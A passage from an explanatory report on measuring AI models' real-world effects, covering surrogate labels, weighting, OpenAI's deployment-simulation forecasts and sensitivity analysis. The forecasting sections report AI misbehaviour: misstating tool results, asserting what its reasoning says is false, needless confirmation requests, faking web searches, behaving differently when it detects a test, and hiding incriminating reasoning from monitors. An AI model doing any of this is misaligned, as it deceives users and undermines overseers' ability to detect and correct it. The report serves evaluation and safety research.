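A log would show 64 percent, compared with 48 percent in the control group, so the models would appear to help by about 16 points. People who used them actually did about 14 points worse than the control group. The last 30 points of the gap are lost after the model has written its answer. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could account for about half of the whole gap, and that accounting for the rest requires observing what people do. They warn that these figures come from one trial and may not generalize.

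The models alone chose the right place to seek help in 56 percent of cases, and the participants who used them did so in 44 percent. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), part of the explanation is that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions and people struggled to tell them apart. A label for "mentions the right condition" counts such a mixed answer as a success. A stricter label, such as whether the user repeats the right condition back, might be a better surrogate, but many people will leave without typing their conclusion.

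Experts who read only the text can also misjudge outcomes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied two clinics in Nigeria where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the assisted plans. But physicians who examined the same patients on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in detection of the conditions tested for. If well-written notes can mislead doctors, transcripts can probably mislead a language model that reads them.

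### Correcting machine labels with a few real outcomes

A partial remedy is to collect real outcomes for a small sample and use them to correct the machine's labels for everyone else. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, show that surrogates can then make an estimate more precise without meeting the usual strong conditions, which they say "almost always fail in practice". A poor surrogate adds little precision but does not bias the estimate.

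In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) tested this kind of calibration on an archive of news headline experiments. A language model's raw output recovered only 39 percent of the effect on human readers, but calibrating it to human responses closed the gap. However, clicks on headlines are easier to collect than data on recovery from illness.

The simplest correction subtracts the model's average error in the small sample from its average label in the large one. This works if the small sample is a random part of the large one, which an outside evaluator's trial is not. Suppose a model labels 90 percent of easy tasks and 80 percent of hard tasks as solved, when the true rates are 85 and 50 percent. Hard tasks make up 20 percent of the trial and half of deployment. The model's average label in deployment is 85 percent and its average error in the trial is 10 points,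 so the corrected estimate is 75 percent. The true rate is 67.5 percent. The estimate is too high because the model is less accurate on hard tasks, which are more common in deployment than in the trial. Weighting the errors by the deployment mix gives an average error of 17.5 points and the correct rate.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a general version of this correction for human ratings of AI output. They ask a language model to rate each item as a person with certain characteristics would, for instance a certain age and gender. They then train a second model, g, to predict real people's ratings y from this machine rating r and a description v of the person and the text. The estimated average rating in the target is

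(1/N) Σ_j g(v_j, r_j) + (1/n) Σ_i α(v_i) [y_i − g(v_i, r_i)]

The first sum runs over the N items in the target, and the second over the n items the evaluator gave to human raters. This is the doubly robust estimator from the coding example with a machine rating added to the predictors. The weight α is zero for items nobody rated. For the rest, it is the density ratio divided by the chance that a rater completes such an item, so it also corrects for raters who skip disturbing content.

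Weights are hard to estimate for text because it can vary in so many ways. Guerdan and colleagues reduced each exchange to 15 numbers and estimated α in a single step. The usual method estimates the density ratio and the completion rate separately and then divides one by the other, which can magnify small errors. The team compared both versions with the best existing method, which corrects machine ratings but assumes that the rated items are a random sample. The table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true average.

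| Data | Weights in one step | Weights in two steps | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | 100% | 85% | 56% |
| Real conversations, ratings by GPT-5 | 93% | 82% | 66% |
| Real conversations, ratings by people | 86% | 32% | 40% |

The new method is much better than its rivals, but with real people's ratings its intervals still missed the true value almost three times as often as they should. Most of these tests used simulated machine ratings, made by adding errors to the human ones. The intervals contained the true value as often as intended when machine and human ratings correlated at about 0.65 or more, but GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.43.

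The method also assumes comparability, meaning that people with the same characteristics would give the same text the same average rating in both populations. If users in the example above solved only 40 percent of hard tasks because they had no supervisor to ask, the corrected estimate would stay at 67.5 percent while the true rate fell to 62.5 percent. A rating of a reply as helpful or safe is also a surrogate for what happens to users. Estimating the outcome directly would require y to be something like users' answers to a follow-up questionnaire.

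### What is possible without the logs?

The formula as Guerdan and colleagues wrote it needs a row for every target conversation, so an outside evaluator cannot use it. But a coarser version needs only a table of each category's share of deployment. If g and α depend only on a few fixed categories, such as the type of task, the user's experience and the machine's label, the first sum becomes each category's share multiplied by its predicted outcome, added up over the categories. The evaluator can calculate the weights from the same shares. In the example of easy and hard tasks, two numbers from the developer would have been enough.

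The evaluator would run the labelling question on its own trial conversations and ask the developer to run it on the logs, with the same model, wording and unit of text. The evaluator would then know how the labels relate to outcomes among its participants, but it would lose any detail outside the categories. If the label is least reliable for some kind of conversation that has no category of its own, the evaluator cannot give those errors the right weight.

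A trial of two model versions can also test whether the label is a valid surrogate for the outcome. Among participants with the same traits and the same label, outcomes should not depend on the version. If they do, the label is not a valid surrogate for comparing those versions. Finding no difference is only limited evidence that the label is valid, because a small trial can easily miss a difference and the next version may differ from both.

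The trial and the table cannot be used to check comparability, because neither contains outcomes for real users. Someone has to ask those users how they fared, and only the developer can link their answers to their conversations. OpenAI's survey shows that this is feasible, but only about 400 of its 4,076 responses could be matched with labels. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode under study was at first available only on phones. Four hundred answers would be enough to estimate a success rate to within about 5 percentage points either way, if the people who ignored the pop-up had fared no differently from those who answered it.

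## How accurate were forecasts checked against real deployment data?

Checking a transported effect directly requires outcomes from real users both with and without the model. The closest thing to such a check concerns the models' own behaviour. OpenAI forecast how often new versions of the model behind ChatGPT would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

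### Replaying real conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It takes a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2, keeps the conversation before each message, and deletes everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. A grader model checks whether each reply falls into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies flagged in each category is the forecast for that category. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of GPT-5.4's replies to real users with the same instructions, and the share flagged in each category is the actual rate.

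This is the transport formula for traits and tasks, with the opening of a conversation, h, in their place:

r(new) = Σ_h P(flagged | do(new model), h) · P∗(h)

The replay supplies the first factor. OpenAI uses the mix of openings from the old model's conversations in place of P∗(h), the mix after the release. The old and new models can answer the same opening, so their replies can be compared case by case, though nobody can compare a person's outcomes with and without a model in this way.

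However, the replay stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted, whether the reply would have harmed them, or what they would have done without a chatbot. The forecasts therefore estimate only how often the model behaves in a given way. They have no control group and don't measure outcomes for users. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but found that this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

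The actual rates also come from a grader's labels. If the grader misses half of all hateful replies, it does so in both the simulation and production, so the forecast can still look perfect.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

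The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April. These came after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Were the forecasts right?

The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

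| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

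The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, got seven right. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where it found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the usual test nine times. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the usual test predicted two.

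Difficult tests can also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies in deliberately hard simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7 percent with ChatGPT's previous model to 90.1 percent with an August update. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in online experiments with the new model.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder than forecasting its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation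 of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and it did not. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the actual result of K flagged replies out of N:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

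The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test). This score depends heavily on common behaviours, a few of which decided the result. Excluding false statements presented as true would have given the simulation the lower average loss, while excluding invented tool results would have left it much further behind. An earlier analysis was more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20), but the team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 instead of 268.

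The simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine, than a forecast of no change. The result for the 11 categories overstates the simulation's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when the change is large, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

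The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change would have been about three times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

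Deployment simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before that release. It is the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI knows of from this period, and it was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence that the search would catch others. Sample size also limits which failures the method can detect. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

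### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with a third measurement. After the release, they replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations. If r(new→old) is the rate when the new model answers openings from the old deployment, and r(new→new) the rate when it answers openings from its own, then

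r(new→old) / r(new) = [r(new→old) / r(new→new)] × [r(new→new) / r(new)]

The left side is the forecast error. The first factor on the right compares results on two sets of conversations, using the same model and test environment, so it isolates the change in conversations. The second factor compares the test environment with production on conversations from the same deployment.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the replay on the new model's own conversations gives 10, and the actual rate is 30. Using old conversations doubled the estimate and the environment cut it to a third, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

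For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. It has since fixed the mismatch.

In a selection diagram, a change in the mix of conversations is a selection node on the task, and weighting can correct for it. A faulty test environment is a selection node on the reply, because the same model responds differently to the same opening. Weighting cannot correct for this because it changes only how much each conversation counts, not the replies themselves. The message filter in the UK institute's trial and the supervision of participants in other trials are also selection nodes on the reply.

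A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, where the developer already knows the right answer. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2, most of it consistent with sampling noise. OpenAI then forecast changes by comparing the two models' simulated rates, so that errors common to both would cancel. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. This method works only if the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor. If the new model used its browser more often than the old one, for example, an unrealistic browser would distort its rates more.

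OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. The blinded evidence therefore comes only from GPT-5.4.

An outside evaluator could run the replay check if the developer published a rate for a deployed model. The evaluator would try to reproduce that rate in its own set-up before relying on it for a new model.

### Simulating tools

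The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over the internet. A single task can involve hundreds of such steps, and each may depend on files or services that have since changed. An unreleased model with access to the real systems could cause the damage that OpenAI is trying to forecast.

OpenAI uses a language model to simulate what each tool would have returned. To make these responses realistic, it gives the model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some online services. The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. It showed a second model a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. The second model picked the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of the extra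 material, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of it, about what guessing would give. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

Companies with fewer resources have to test in a cruder environment. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes using simulated conversations to screen customer-service agents before customers use them. The simulations revealed faulty tool calls and a misconfigured server. But the developers replaced every tool that changes stored data with a stand-in that returned made-up responses, so they could not test delays, lasting changes to customers' records or the behaviour of the systems behind the tools.

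### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with ordinary tests, including coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit deception.

| Share of conversations | Real | Simulated | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
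| GPT-5.2 classifies them as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model's reasoning refers to grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

In the first row, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the ordinary tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

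The simulated rates in the table are slightly lower than the real ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this may be because tool errors and other surprises, which make a model suspect it is being tested, are more common in production than in a simulation without invented tool responses.

Simulated sessions have matched real ones less closely with newer models and longer tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. A judge shown a real session alongside one simulated with Astra picked the simulated one as real 42.6 percent of the time.

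In this simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference persisted when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test. But OpenAI identifies misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Part of the difference could therefore be due to Astra's misbehaviour being harder to detect, and a more realistic simulation would not solve that problem.

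### WildChat in place of private logs

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection that the groups in Anthropic's pilot used to try out their questions. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the share flagged with the actual rates in ChatGPT.

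The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a respectable result for conversations that were two to three years old. An outsider could use WildChat to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to reliably detect a 50 percent change between releases.

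Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. For the paper's categories of misaligned behaviour, WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grader saw the reasoning and 3.1 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a broader analysis that added the older models o3 and GPT-5 and used 19 categories. The average error in the misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. Across all categories, 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the models in those conversations predate the behavior.

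Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to continue in the background. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 times for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Presumably the two figures use different kinds of average, and a few very large errors pushed up the higher one. Either way, WildChat is a poor basis for forecasts about agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were just a single greeting.

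Weighting might improve the forecasts for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll sampled WildChat at random, but an evaluator with a developer's table of topics could weight the conversations to match current use. Weighting would not work for long agent sessions, because WildChat has almost none and the overlap condition fails.

A simpler way for a developer to help outsiders would be to publish the actual rates for its current model. GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as a simulation based on private conversations did, and publishing 20 rates would reveal no one's messages. The old rates would be least useful when a new model behaves very differently from the last one, which is when a forecast matters most.

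### How quickly do prompts change?

Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's made only a modest difference, but the two models came out a few months apart and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work as well for a model with new abilities, since people would use such a model for new kinds of work.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured drift within WildChat. They compared sets of English prompts using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. They then trained small language models on one set of prompts, tested them on another, and compared each with the same kind of model trained on prompts from the same group as the test prompts.

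| Prompts compared | Similarity | Comparisons lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of all prompts | 0.96 | not tested |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 | 44% |
| Groups of users | 0.61 | 87% |
| Regions, such as California and Tokyo | 0.05 | 88% |

Later prompts tended to be longer and less casual, with more explicit instructions about format. The users were volunteers who joined and left at different times, so the figures don't separate changes in people's habits from changes in who took part.

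The similarity score is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more similar than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often in the comparison between groups. The study design partly explains this, because the competing model in the comparison over time had also trained on prompts from the earlier period. Even so, evaluators should expect a similar mismatch when they measure effects on people. A large change in how users phrase requests may not change a model's effect, while a small shift from experts to beginners could change it considerably.

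Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is deployed. In OpenAI's data, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI's own changes, such as edits to the standing instructions ChatGPT receives. Williams and colleagues sampled conversation openings from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

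An evaluator who weights a trial with a developer's table therefore needs to know the dates of the conversations used to make the table. Fixing broken code became much less common in Anthropic's coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. By the end of that period, a table from October 2025 would have given these tasks almost twice the correct weight.

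## What can be reported if an important difference went unmeasured?

Even with an up-to-date table, an evaluator can correct only for recorded characteristics. The corrected estimate still depends on the assumption that participants and real users who match on those characteristics respond alike on average. If that is doubtful, the evaluator can report a range from a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how much a conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong by a stated amount.

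### Why the assumption is untestable

The logs contain no outcomes, so they cannot test the assumption that no important difference went unmeasured. Suppose motivated programmers gain more from a coding assistant, and 90 percent of the participants in a trial are motivated. The share among real users might be 90 percent or 40 percent. The trial results and the developer's table would look the same either way, but the average effect in deployment would differ. In *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022) state more generally that without outcomes from people outside the trial, no data can confirm or refute an assumption about how their outcomes differ from those of matching participants.

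Outcomes from current users would test only half of the assumption, because they show how users do with the assistant but not how they would do without it. Suppose the trial predicts that users succeed at 61 percent of tasks with the assistant and would succeed at 50 percent without it. A survey might confirm the 61 percent. But if those users would have succeeded at 60 percent on their own, the assistant's effect is 1 percentage point instead of 11.

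When an effect modifier is hidden, enrolling more participants can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true effect. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) simulated such trials in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true effect about half the time with 200 participants, but only about 7 percent of the time with 5,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

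### A modifier that only the trial recorded

The error from one missing modifier is the product of two numbers. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, prove that

true effect = estimate + influence × (average among users − average among matching participants)

The *influence* is how much the effect changes when the modifier rises by one unit. The formula is exact if the effect changes linearly with the modifier and the influence is the same for everyone. A yes-or-no trait such as "motivated" always meets the first condition.

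In the coding example, weighting by experience and task gave an effect of +11 points. Suppose that in each of the four groups, motivated people gain 10 points more than others, and that 90 percent of participants but 40 percent of real users are motivated. The weighted estimate is then too high by 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5 points, so the true effect is +6. With the same shares, the true effect would be zero if motivated people gained 22 points more than others, since 22 × 0.5 = 11.

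The error can also go the other way if enthusiasts stay out of the trial, as some stayed out of METR's. If 40 percent of participants and 90 percent of users were motivated, the true effect among users would be +16.

Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, developed methods for an effect modifier that the trial recorded but the target data lack. The evaluator uses the trial to estimate how much the modifier changes the effect, then tries a range of possible averages for the modifier in the target population. One version needs only averages of the other characteristics, so it works with a developer's table. In the coding example, the effect is 2 + 10v points, where v is the share of motivated users, so it lies between +2 and +12 points whatever that share is.

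That range treats the influence as known, but the trial measures it imprecisely because only 100 of the 1,000 programmers are unmotivated. If about half the tasks succeed, the 95 percent interval for the influence runs from roughly −11 to +31 points, even before weighting. Nguyen and colleagues advise including a suspected modifier even when its influence is not statistically significant.

Sometimes the missing variable matters little. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their method with artificial data modelled on a trial of two HIV treatments in 933 people. The newer treatment raised patients' CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, by 36.6 more than the older one. Severe immune suppression affected 46 percent of participants, but the data on the target population did not include it. When the researchers varied its assumed prevalence in the target population from 20 to 60 percent, the estimated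 effect moved only from 36.2 to 39.3, and the confidence interval around each of those two estimates was about 20 wide.

If the trial did not record the modifier either, this method fails because there is no data for estimating the modifier's influence. An evaluator can still set limits on the influence and on the gap between users and participants. If the influence is at most 20 points and the gap in motivation is at most 0.3, the error is at most 6 points and the true effect lies between +5 and +17. But the limit on the gap must apply to the difference that remains after weighting, between users and participants with the same experience and the same kind of task. Nguyen and colleagues consider the average of an unrecorded variable in a weighted trial too obscure for anyone to judge.

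### Limiting the shift in outcomes

The *Sharp Bounds* method does not require the evaluator to name a modifier. It assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics in the same arm, the ratio of each outcome's frequency in the target to its frequency in the trial lies between 1/Λ and Λ, where Λ (Lambda) is a number the evaluator chooses. With Λ = 1, each outcome is equally common among matching people in both populations. With Λ = 2, it can be between half and twice as common in the target as in the trial. The limit covers the combined effect of all unmeasured differences, including differences in the treatment itself, such as the message filter in the UK institute's trial.

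To find the highest average outcome that Λ allows, the evaluator gives as much weight as possible to the best outcomes. If one outcome were below its maximum weight while a worse one was above its minimum, moving weight from the worse to the better would raise the average. At the highest average, therefore, all outcomes above some threshold have their weight multiplied by Λ, and all those below it have their weight divided by Λ. At most one outcome, at the threshold, gets something in between. Because the weights must still add up to 1, the top 1/(Λ + 1) of the original weight gets the increase.

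To find the highest average for an arm, the evaluator sorts its participants by outcome and divides each participant's weight by Λ. The evaluator then distributes the remaining weight from the best outcome down, raising each participant to the maximum weight before moving to the next. Starting from the worst outcome instead gives the lowest average.

Suppose five people with the model score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, each with a weight of 0.2, and Λ is 1.5. Each weight can then range from 0.133 to 0.3. Setting all five weights to 0.133 uses 0.667 of the total weight. The remaining 0.333 is just enough to raise two of them to 0.3.

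| Score with the model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Weights for the highest average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Weights for the lowest average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 5 |

If five people without the model score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the same steps give an average between 2.5 and 3.5. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3, and the true effect is between 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and 7 − 2.5 = 4.5.

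The *tipping point* is the smallest Λ at which the range includes zero, about 2.45 in this example. An evaluator can report it without choosing a Λ, and readers can judge whether outcomes could differ that much.

The coding example is much more fragile. Suppose again that 61 percent of tasks succeed with the assistant and 50 percent without it, and ignore the four groups for simplicity. With Λ = 1.1, the effect lies between about +3 and +19 points, and the tipping point is only 1.13. At that value, the failure rate rises from 39 to 44 percent with the assistant and falls from 50 to 44 percent without it, leaving no effect.

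This worst case is rather pessimistic, because the method lets outcomes in the two arms shift in opposite directions, and many real differences would shift them in the same direction. For instance, unsupervised people may do worse both with and without the assistant, so the assistant's effect may hardly change.

The algorithm's range can also be wider than necessary. The theory requires the adjusted weights to add up correctly within each group of matching people, but the algorithm checks only the total for each arm. An evaluator with four groups could run the algorithm separately in each and combine the results using the deployment shares.

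Asiaee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated trials with 500 participants each and a true effect of 2.25.

| Λ | Ranges that contained the true effect | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 0.74 |
| 1.4 | 98% | 1.36 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 1.63 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 2.76 |

Even Λ = 2 gave a much narrower range than assuming only that outcomes are bounded, which gave a range 14.6 wide. A Λ of 1.5 was enough, even though some outcomes differed in frequency by a factor of about 2.3, because the actual shift was not the worst case.

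The results are less encouraging for yes-or-no outcomes such as success or failure. With Λ = 2, the range for the effect had an average width of 0.98, or 98 percentage points, when the effect can only lie between −100 and +100. Asiaee and colleagues call these ranges the tightest among the four kinds of outcome they tried. For success rates, the method is informative only when Λ is close to 1. It also does not yet provide confidence intervals that allow for sampling error, and the paper includes no real trial.

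### Bias functions and differences between sites

An evaluator can also put a limit directly on the difference in effects. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, define a *bias function* for each arm a:

u(a, z) = average Y(a) among participants with characteristics z − average Y(a) among target members with characteristics z

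The difference δ = u(1, z) − u(0, z) is how much more participants gain than matching people in the target. If δ is the same for everyone, the true effect is the transported estimate minus δ. In the motivation example δ is 5 points, but the evaluator could have tried that value without thinking of motivation.

Dahabreh and colleagues chose a range for δ by looking at how much results varied between the 10 centres in a trial of the drug peginterferon for hepatitis C. The average platelet count after nine months differed between centres by up to 40 among treated patients and up to 56 among untreated ones, so they tried values of δ from −60 to +60. When they carried the result from one centre to another, the estimated effect changed sign only if δ was below about −25 or −30. They judged the result only moderately sensitive, although that threshold is well inside the range they had chosen. Some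 of the variation between centres was probably chance, since the two centres they used had only about 50 patients per arm.

Subtracting a constant can push a success rate below 0 or above 100 percent. For yes-or-no outcomes, Dahabreh and colleagues instead multiply the odds of success in each arm by a chosen factor, which keeps the rate in that range. In the coding example, the effect would disappear if the odds of success were 20 percent lower with the assistant and 25 percent higher without it.

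*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) uses several trials to work out which differences between places matter. Suppose a coding assistant raises success by 5 points in a trial with neither supervision nor deadlines, and by 17 points in a trial with both. If the effects of the two features add up, they contribute 12 points together, but the trials don't show how much comes from each, so the effect for users with deadlines but no supervision could be anything. If the evaluator assumes that neither feature can change the effect by more than 10 points, deadlines must contribute between 2 and 10 points, and the effect for these users lies between +7 and +15.

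A third trial with deadlines alone would separate the features. Enrolling more people in the same two trials would not, because two sites provide only one comparison between sites.

Boyarsky and colleagues tested their framework on microcredit experiments from seven countries, predicting the effect on household revenue in one country from the other six. The actual estimates were similar for Bosnia (79.8 units of revenue) and Morocco (80.9). The six source countries provided five comparisons, but the model had nine terms describing the lending conditions. The researchers added assumptions one at a time:

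- a limit on the size of each term's influence
- a rule that higher interest rates do not increase the benefit of credit
- a rule that combinations and squares of conditions matter no more than any single condition

After the first two, the ranges for both countries still included zero. The third narrowed Bosnia's range from about 4,390 units wide to 90, and the new range, 37 to 127, contains the actual estimate. Morocco's range remained −1,653 to 4,763 because its lending conditions differed from those in the other countries, and data from the six countries gave no information about those differences.

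The narrow range for Bosnia is weaker evidence than it looks. It widened to between −1,070 and 1,407 once the researchers allowed for sampling error. In four of the seven ways they divided the data, no set of influences fitted both the data and the assumptions. Nearly all the precision came from the full version of the third rule, which is debatable. A milder version, which compared each combination only with the conditions that make it up, left the sign unresolved.

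Evaluators of AI models have even fewer sites to work with. METR's two trials of coding tools differed in the tools, the pay and the people, so evaluators cannot tell which of these changed the effect by comparing the two. A trial that deliberately varied supervision and deadlines across several companies would be more useful for setting limits on the effect than a larger trial at one company.

### How large a limit is reasonable?

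The conclusion can depend on the limit chosen for a hidden modifier's influence. In one set of simulations by Asiaee and colleagues, where the other assumptions held, the resulting range never contained the true effect when this limit was too low, and always did once the limit reached the true value.

Evaluators usually judge how much an unmeasured modifier could matter by comparing it with the modifiers they did measure. In the coding example's linear regression, the difference in experience moved the estimate by 6 points and the difference in task types moved it by 3.6. An unmeasured modifier as strong as experience would put the effect between +5 and +17. It would have to be almost twice as strong as experience to erase the effect.

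For modifiers without a natural unit, the omitted-variable method replaces the influence and the gap with two shares: the share of the remaining variation in effects that the modifier explains, and the share it explains of the remaining variation in who is in the trial. The conclusion can change sign only if the product of the two shares exceeds a threshold. In an example by Asiaee and colleagues, the threshold is 0.04, and the product for age, the strongest measured modifier, is 0.02. The threshold depends on how much the effect varies between matching people, which no trial can observe directly. The researchers suggest an upper limit on this variation based on how much outcomes vary in each arm, but this limit holds only if people who do well with the treatment don't tend to do worse than others without it.

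Critics can reasonably object that little can be inferred about unmeasured traits from measured ones. A developer publishes the traits a language model can identify from a conversation, and an evaluator records those that fit on a form. Motivation and supervision may be missing because they are hard to record, but they could matter just as much. Several weak effect modifiers can also have a strong combined effect.

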